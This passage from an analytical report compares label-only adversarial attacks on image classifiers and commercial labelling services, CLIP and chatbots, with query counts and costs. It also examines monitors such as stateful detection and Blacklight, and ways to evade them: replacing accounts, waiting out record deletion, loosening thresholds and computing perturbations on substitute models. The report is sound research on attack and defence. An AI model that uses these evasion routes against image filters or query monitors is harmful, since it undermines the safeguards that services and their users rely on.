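If h is 0.12, the Boundary Attack's final median on ResNet-50, a strength threshold of 0.05 requires z to be at least 2.4, which one random pattern in 120 reaches. A threshold of 0.1 requires a z of only 1.2, which one in nine reaches. Doubling the threshold makes a random pattern about 14 times as likely to succeed.

The developers' own results for the fixed version on ResNet-50 show the effect of a stricter threshold. The second row of this table uses an L2 threshold of 5, which is 3.3 brightness steps per value if the change is spread evenly.

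| Threshold | 100 queries | 500 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 steps (L-infinity 0.05) | 62.0% | 90.0% | 100% |
| 3.3 steps (L2 distance 5) | 14.5% | 34.5% | 67.5% |

The Boundary Attack also reaches this distance quickly. In its published example, the image was at an L2 distance of 35 from the original after 1,053 queries, already closer than a pattern of strength 0.1. The reduction from 1.2 million queries to 15 is 80,000-fold. Judging by that one example, the looser threshold accounts for a factor of roughly 1,000 and the better search for about 70.

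The DPAttack paper says the attacker aims to keep the change within an "imperceptible" limit. That word is doubtful at a threshold of 0.05 and hard to defend at 0.1. Where a brightened patch borders a darkened one, the two differ by twice the threshold, which is 26 steps at 0.05 and 51 at 0.1, a fifth of the full brightness range. A viewer might overlook this in foliage or gravel, but on a clear sky or a face it would look like coarse, blotchy grain. Debenedetti and colleagues found a change of 32 steps noticeable, though the content stayed recognisable.

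An attacker who wants to get a photograph past an automatic filter may accept visible grain, since the people who later see the photograph will still recognise what it shows. But if a moderator reviews uploads, the grain may reveal the attack.

### When a changed label is a wrong label

Under DPAttack's general rule, an attack succeeds when the top label changes. On an ImageNet network this nearly always means an error, because each picture has one correct category out of 1,000. But the new top label on a labelling service may also be correct, as "sky" may have been for qFool's picture of a flag.

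Some earlier live tests used stricter rules for success, such as requiring the original label to disappear from the top five. An attacker who wants to hide something from a search or a filter has to meet a rule like this, which would probably take more than 10 to 20 queries.

DPAttack is untargeted, so we can infer little from its query counts about how many queries it takes to force one particular label, which is harder. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) introduces a targeted attack, TEA, and reports that it beats HopSkipJump and CGBA at budgets below 1,000 queries.

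### A few cents per picture

At Google's price of $1.50 per thousand images, 20 queries cost 3 cents, and the monthly allowance of 1,000 free images covers 50 such attacks. If the attacker must continue until the attack succeeds, the average of 180 queries on ResNet-50 would cost 27 cents, and the free allowance would cover five pictures. ADBA's average of 249 queries would cost 37 cents, about 10 cents more per picture than the newer attack.

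The paper on TEA justifies its small budget by saying that practical limits are often between a few hundred and a few thousand queries. The large services' quotas allow paying customers far more. Small budgets matter more on a service that checks for series of similar pictures, though a variant of DPAttack with added noise evaded one such monitor in the laboratory.

Fees are a modest constraint for researchers at these budgets. Testing one more attack on 200 images, with up to 1,000 queries each, would cost at most $300 at Google's price. Doing so on four services at two thresholds would cost up to $2,400 if the other three charged the same.

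### Models that combine images and text

The same researchers also attacked a version of CLIP, a model that compares an image with a list of written labels and picks the best match. Each attack used only the label the model picked. The images came from ObjectNet, a collection of pictures of everyday objects in unusual settings. Within 500 queries, DPAttack succeeded on 67.5 percent of the images and ADBA on 49.5 percent. Within 1,000 queries, the rates were 78.5 and 61.0 percent.

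CLIP chooses from a fixed list of labels, so a label-only attack works on it as on any other classifier. A chatbot describes a picture in its own words, so the attacker has to either ask it a question with a few fixed answers or decide whether each new description counts as wrong. Each query to a flagship model also costs several times as much as one to a labelling service.

Attackers can avoid most queries to the target by using substitute models. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) describes an attack on commercial chatbots that computes the whole perturbation on models the attacker runs locally. One version guides the computation with a small, fixed number of queries to the target. The other uses a different model for guidance and sends the target no queries until the picture is finished. The paper's query count leaves out the final query that tests the picture. One extra query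 is negligible in an attack that uses thousands, but including it here would raise the second version's count from zero to one.

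## Query monitoring and the methods of recorded attackers

An attack of 10 to 20 queries can look like a customer trying out a few photographs, but a random walk stands out because it sends the service thousands of almost identical pictures. Two research groups built monitors for such series, and both detected the Boundary Attack within its first few dozen queries. It is harder to find out whether anyone outside research runs long series of queries against a live service. The real attackers whose methods researchers have studied used much simpler tricks, such as blurring a logo.

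### Thousands of nearly identical images

In the Boundary Attack's published example, the image was at an L2 distance of 2.6 from the original after 8,272 queries. By the flat-boundary estimate, the best sideways step at that point is about 4 percent of that distance. Two images proposed from the same position then differ by about a tenth of a brightness level per value, so more than nine in ten values would be identical in ordinary image files. The images in the remaining 192,000 queries are all about as close to the original or closer, so any two of them differ by at most three or four levels per value if the difference is spread evenly.

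Successive queries in an attack are usually much more alike than those from a customer who sends unrelated photographs. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, compared successive queries from several attacks with 2,000 random pairs of ImageNet pictures. On average, the L2 distance between the attack queries was 20 to 380 times smaller than between the random pictures.

### Stateful detection

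An ordinary classifier processes each image without any record of earlier ones. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed a monitor that stores each customer's recent queries and raises an alarm when a new query resembles too many of them.

The monitor stores a list of 256 numbers for each image instead of the image itself. A small neural network, the similarity encoder, computes the list. The researchers trained the encoder to give similar lists to an image and a slightly rotated, shifted or brightened copy, and different lists to unrelated images. Comparing the images directly by L2 distance would miss many such copies, since a small rotation changes most pixel values. It would also require the service to keep every customer's pictures, which takes more space and puts customers' privacy at risk.

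For each new query, the monitor finds the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same customer and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is below a threshold, it raises an alarm, clears the customer's history and can cancel the account. The researchers set the threshold so that 0.1 percent of the training images would raise an alarm if a customer sent them all in random order.

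The monitor was tested on CIFAR-10 against targeted attacks with an L-infinity threshold of 0.05. The Boundary Attack needed an average of 14,720 queries per image and set off 288 alarms. The label-only attack by Ilyas and colleagues needed 325,200 queries and set off 6,377 alarms. Both attacks always succeeded, provided the attacker could replace the account after every alarm.

Both results work out at one alarm per 51 queries. The monitor needs 50 earlier queries for comparison, so query 51 is the first that can raise an alarm, and these attacks raised one at almost every opportunity. The number of accounts an attacker loses is therefore roughly

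accounts = queries / 51.

If the same ratio held for ImageNet pictures, which the researchers didn't test, an attacker would lose 34 accounts over the 1,752 queries HopSkipJump takes to reach an L2 distance of 10, and 89 over the Boundary Attack's 4,555. A run of 1.2 million queries would lose the attacker about 23,500 accounts. An attacker who finishes within 50 queries would lose none, so this monitor can't catch the shortest attacks on commercial services.

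Chen, Carlini and Wagner also tested attackers who knew about the monitor and tried to disguise their queries. The most effective disguise they found reduced the number of alarms to 97 per image, using about 13,400 queries. They estimated what it would take for such an attacker to use a single account without ever raising an alarm. If the service kept each query for 100 hours, the attacker would have to wait for old records to expire, and one image would take more than a year. If it instead kept each customer's last 10,000 queries, the attacker would have to pay for about 970,000 queries, which would raise the fee at Google's price from about $20 to about $1,500.

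The service's own costs are small. A list of 256 numbers takes up 512 bytes. A customer who used Google's full quota for 100 hours would send 10.8 million images, and the lists for those images would fill 5.5 gigabytes. The researchers estimate that storing the lists would cost 14 cents a month.

False alarms are a bigger problem. At a rate of 0.1 percent, an honest customer who submits 100,000 photographs would set off about 100 alarms, so a service could hardly cancel an account after a single alarm. The researchers acknowledge that a lower rate may be necessary in practice. The 0.1 percent rate is based on unrelated pictures, so a shop that photographs hundreds of shoes against the same white background, or a customer who sends successive frames of a video, could look much more like an attacker.

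The monitor also has no queries to examine when an attacker prepares the picture on a substitute network. The researchers suggest training the classifier on altered images made with other networks for this case. In their test, this reduced the success rate of one untargeted substitute attack from 59.1 to 16.4 percent. But it also raised the classifier's error rate on ordinary pictures from 7.8 to 14.6 percent, a serious drawback for a service whose customers mostly want correct labels.

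### Blacklight

Cancelling accounts has little effect on an attacker who has many. Blacklight therefore compares each query with earlier queries from all customers and refuses to answer if it finds a close match. It stores a fingerprint of each image, which it computes in four steps.

1. It rounds every pixel value coarsely, to steps of 50 on the scale from 0 to 255, so that most tiny changes disappear.
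2. It lays all the values out in one long row and takes every run of 50 neighbouring values. An ImageNet picture has 150,479 such runs, most of which overlap.
3. It applies a one-way hash function to each run. This turns the run into a number that looks random and changes completely if any value in the run changes. A secret ingredient prevents outsiders from calculating the same numbers.
4. It sorts the numbers and keeps the top 50.

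Two images count as a match if their fingerprints share more than 25 numbers. A small change that leaves most runs intact also leaves most of the top 50 numbers the same, while unrelated photographs share almost none.

Li, Shan and colleagues tested Blacklight with targeted attacks on four image collections, and the table shows their results for two of them. The third column is the average number of queries before the first detection, and the fourth is the share of the attack's queries that Blacklight recognised. The last column is the median number of queries the attack needs without a monitor.

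| Attack | Images | First detection | Recognised | Median without monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | ImageNet | 48 | 94.9% | 69,509 |
| HopSkipJump | ImageNet | 7 | 98.3% | 12,625 |
| Ilyas and colleagues, label-only | ImageNet | 6 | 95.2% | over 100,000 |
| Boundary Attack | CIFAR-10 | 28 | 68.8% | 2,076 |
| HopSkipJump | CIFAR-10 | 6 | 96.4% | 957 |
| Ilyas and colleagues, label-only | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 98.4% | 6,447 |

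The Boundary Attack would have cost 7 cents at Google's price by the time Blacklight first detected it. The paper reports that detection always came within the first 1 percent of the queries a median attack needs. This slightly overstates the result, since 28 out of 2,076 queries is 1.3 percent.

The Boundary Attack takes longer to detect because it starts far from the original image, where its steps are large and successive images differ more. On CIFAR-10, Blacklight recognised only about two thirds of the attack's queries, yet once it refused to answer those, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Blacklight probably missed the large early steps but caught the small later ones, which an attack needs to finish.

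Blacklight deletes its records regularly, for example once a day. An attacker could stop at each refusal and continue after the next deletion. On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump would then take an average of 1,092 days per picture and the Boundary Attack 2,285 days.

The false-alarm rate was below 0.1 percent on the test images. A false alarm also does less harm than under stateful detection, because the customer loses one answer but keeps the account. However, Blacklight compares queries across all customers, and the test collections contain few duplicates. On a real website, thousands of people may upload the same popular picture, and identical pictures have identical fingerprints. The service could safely return the same stored answer for every exact copy, since repeating a query gives an attacker no new information. Copies resaved at lower quality differ slightly from the original and are harder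 to tell apart from an attack.

A fingerprint takes up at most 1,600 bytes, about 1 percent of the uncompressed picture, so a million of them need at most 1.6 gigabytes. Searching 100,000 earlier fingerprints takes a few milliseconds, and the time barely grows with the size of the collection because the program looks up each number in the fingerprint directly. By contrast, comparing one ImageNet picture with a million others pixel by pixel took 23 minutes. A commercial service may need 0.3 seconds to answer a query, so the fingerprint search adds little delay.

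Li, Shan and colleagues also compared Blacklight with stateful detection on CIFAR-10. Stateful detection flagged less than 2 percent of the queries, and 78 to 100 percent of the attacks against it succeeded, while none succeeded against Blacklight. The comparison overstates the gap, because stateful detection clears its history after each alarm and so can flag at most about one query in 51. It also relies on new accounts being costly, but this test assumed they were free.

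To test how well Blacklight would detect more efficient attacks, the researchers kept only a few evenly spaced queries from each run. With 50 queries per run, Blacklight detected 89 percent of Boundary Attack runs and every run of the other attacks. With ten, it detected 48 percent of Boundary Attack runs and 91 percent of HopSkipJump runs. These figures are only a rough guide to methods such as DPAttack, because a sample of queries from a long attack isn't the same as a short attack.

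Detection also became less reliable when the attacker accepted a larger change to the picture. At four times the usual threshold, Blacklight detected only 40 percent of Boundary Attack runs and 40 percent of HopSkipJump runs on CIFAR-10. Requiring 15 matching numbers instead of 25 raised detection of Boundary Attack to 95 percent but did not improve detection of HopSkipJump. It also raised the false-alarm rate to 0.74 percent, at which a service that receives a million pictures a day would wrongly refuse 7,400 of them.

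Researchers have since reported attacks that evade such monitors, so the detection rates above apply only to the attacks tested in the two papers.

### Do commercial services monitor queries?

Both papers describe laboratory tests, but other researchers' live tests provide indirect evidence about commercial image services. In the QEBA test, Face++ answered more than 6,000 queries about variations of one pair of faces. In 2023, the commercial detector of sexual images answered roughly 100,000 queries about altered versions of 200 pictures. Neither service seems to have blocked series of similar images at that volume, though both may have recorded them. A provider that charges per query also has little reason to refuse queries, and the websites that use its classifier bear most of the harm from a successful attack.

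Facebook has described a defence against long series of queries in its spam filter, which *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) presents as a stack of four layers. The first layers, which don't necessarily use machine learning, are meant to stop attacks that depend on volume, including those that send many queries. Few events reach the last layer, where deep neural networks are most useful.

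The filter combines the results of several layers and responds after a delay. The delay may hinder a random walk more than any fee, because the walk has to wait for each answer. If every answer took an hour, the 4,555 queries the Boundary Attack needs to reach an L2 distance of 10 would take 190 days. Some attackers get no usable answer. When a post attracts few readers, its author may not know whether a filter hid it or people weren't interested.

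### What phishers did

To find evidence of real attacks, Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They then asked a well-known security company for data from its phishing detector. Phishing pages imitate the login page of a bank or other company to steal passwords, and the detector uses deep learning to measure how closely a page resembles the real one.

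In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages, which experts then had to check by hand. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers looked more closely at 100 of the others, and two of them noted which tricks each page seemed to use. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, reprint the counts. The most common were:

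| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |

The counts, including those for four rarer tricks such as a patterned background, add up to 147, which means that many pages combined several tricks. None of these tricks requires a search through thousands of nearly identical images. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that such techniques have been known for decades.

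Uncertain cases are a sensible place to look for the results of a label-only attack, because an attack that keeps the change as small as possible ends just past the decision boundary, where a classifier is least certain. But if an attacker kept going until the detector confidently accepted the page, that page would not be among these 9,000. Even if the 100 pages were a random sample of the group and none came from an optimised attack, up to 3 percent of the group, or about 270 pages, still could have.

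The two papers also describe the 9,000 pages differently. Yuan and colleagues call them false negatives, meaning phishing pages that the detector let through. The original researchers' slides describe them as pages that the detector was uncertain about and that went to human experts. By this first-hand account, some of the pages may never have reached a victim.

Yuan and colleagues note that only the phishers could say how they arrived at their tricks. A blurred logo, for example, may have been a guess, the result of repeated testing or a poor copy.

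These tricks have a drawback, because a phishing page must also fool people. In a study with 470 participants, Yuan and colleagues found that people recognised the real evasive pages more often than ordinary phishing pages. Phishers evidently accept visible changes, so a method whose main advantage is making invisible ones may be of little use to them.

### A contest that counted queries

The annual Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition provides a rare record of how people attack a classifier when queries count against them. In the phishing part of the 2021 contest, participants had to get pages past detectors they couldn't inspect. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-place team used 608. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, both teams relied only on their knowledge of the field.

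*Evading Anti-Phishing Models* (Gao, Ampel and Samtani, 2024) describes the method of the first two teams. They hid the phishing page in encoded form inside a harmless one, and the visitor's browser decoded and displayed it. The detectors analysed the page's source code, where the content was mostly harmless. The method exploits the difference between the source code and the displayed page, so it doesn't depend on the exact position of a decision boundary.

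The winning team was the last to submit its solution, and the third-placed team was the first. The difference of 288 queries between them would cost 43 cents at Google's price, far less than an hour of a specialist's time. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that time matters more than the number of queries, and that an attack with few queries may take a long time. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences in machine learning published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human labour.

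Gao and colleagues took part in the 2022 contest, which had ten phishing pages and eight detectors. A team earned a point whenever a detector's score for a page fell below 0.1 and the page still looked the same. The organisers had retrained the detectors on the previous year's entries, and the 2021 winners' method earned only 20 of 80 points. The team then tried hiding harmless content, taken from ten websites, behind the phishing page. Content from one website worked far better than the rest, and the team finished third with 46 points.

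They report no query count, but their tables contain 328 scores, each for one page and one detector. If each score was one query and they left out no attempts, they used about as many queries as the 2021 winners. The detectors returned scores, which made the task easier than a label-only attack, and web pages have no equivalent of an L2 distance. An efficient label-only attack such as ADBA would also need only a few hundred queries on some image networks. The contests therefore show that knowing how a detector works can replace most of the search, but not that people need fewer queries than algorithms.

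### Two explanations for the missing cases

Few label-only attacks have been recorded. Attackers may have easier methods that don't need long searches, or the attacks may happen without anyone noticing.

The first explanation fits the phishing pages and the contest. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, adds an economic argument, which Apruzzese and colleagues quote. He argues that most of the cost for a criminal business lies in building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving a recognisable trace, not in optimising an adversarial example. If this is right, reducing the query count from thousands to 20 will barely change what criminals do. Optimised attacks should appear first where defenders have blocked the crude tricks, or where a single picture is valuable enough to justify the effort. Monitors on live services should find few long series of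 similar images, and most of those should come from researchers.

The second explanation is that successful attacks are hard to recognise. Every filter makes mistakes, and a forbidden picture that gets through because of faint added noise looks like any other mistake. The attacker may have practised on the provider's own interface, where the queries look like ordinary paid use, so the website receives only the finished picture. Few defenders know what to look for. Yuan and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which only 5 of 28 organisations had a working knowledge of such attacks, and a 2022 survey in which 28.7 percent of practitioners reported any. If attacks go unseen, known cases should rise as more services install monitors, and specialists who examine pictures that got past a filter should find optimised noise in some of them.

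Practitioners' low level of knowledge fits both explanations, because they have little reason to study attacks they never encounter. An empty incident database also fits both, because an attack is recorded only if somebody notices and reports it, and an image that evades a filter seldom makes the news.

Apruzzese and colleagues write that real attackers may compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)", and call for forensic methods that could identify optimised images. Their title also leaves out attacks that compute no gradients, such as the Boundary Attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that no real attacker is known to have used gradients to evade network intrusion detection, but it relies on the same group's earlier work for this claim and adds no new evidence.

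The first explanation is better supported for phishing, because researchers looked at real pages and found simple tricks. The evidence for image services is much thinner. Phishers have to fool a person as well as a detector and can redesign the whole page, while someone who wants to upload a particular photograph has fewer options. Cropping or blurring the photograph may still be enough, but the phishing data can't show that.

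Image service providers could test the two explanations on their own records. Fingerprints of a million queries fit into less than two gigabytes, so a provider could run a monitor such as Blacklight for a few months without blocking anyone and count the long series of similar images. The provider would then have to separate attackers from researchers and from customers who submit similar pictures, which the monitor can't do by itself.
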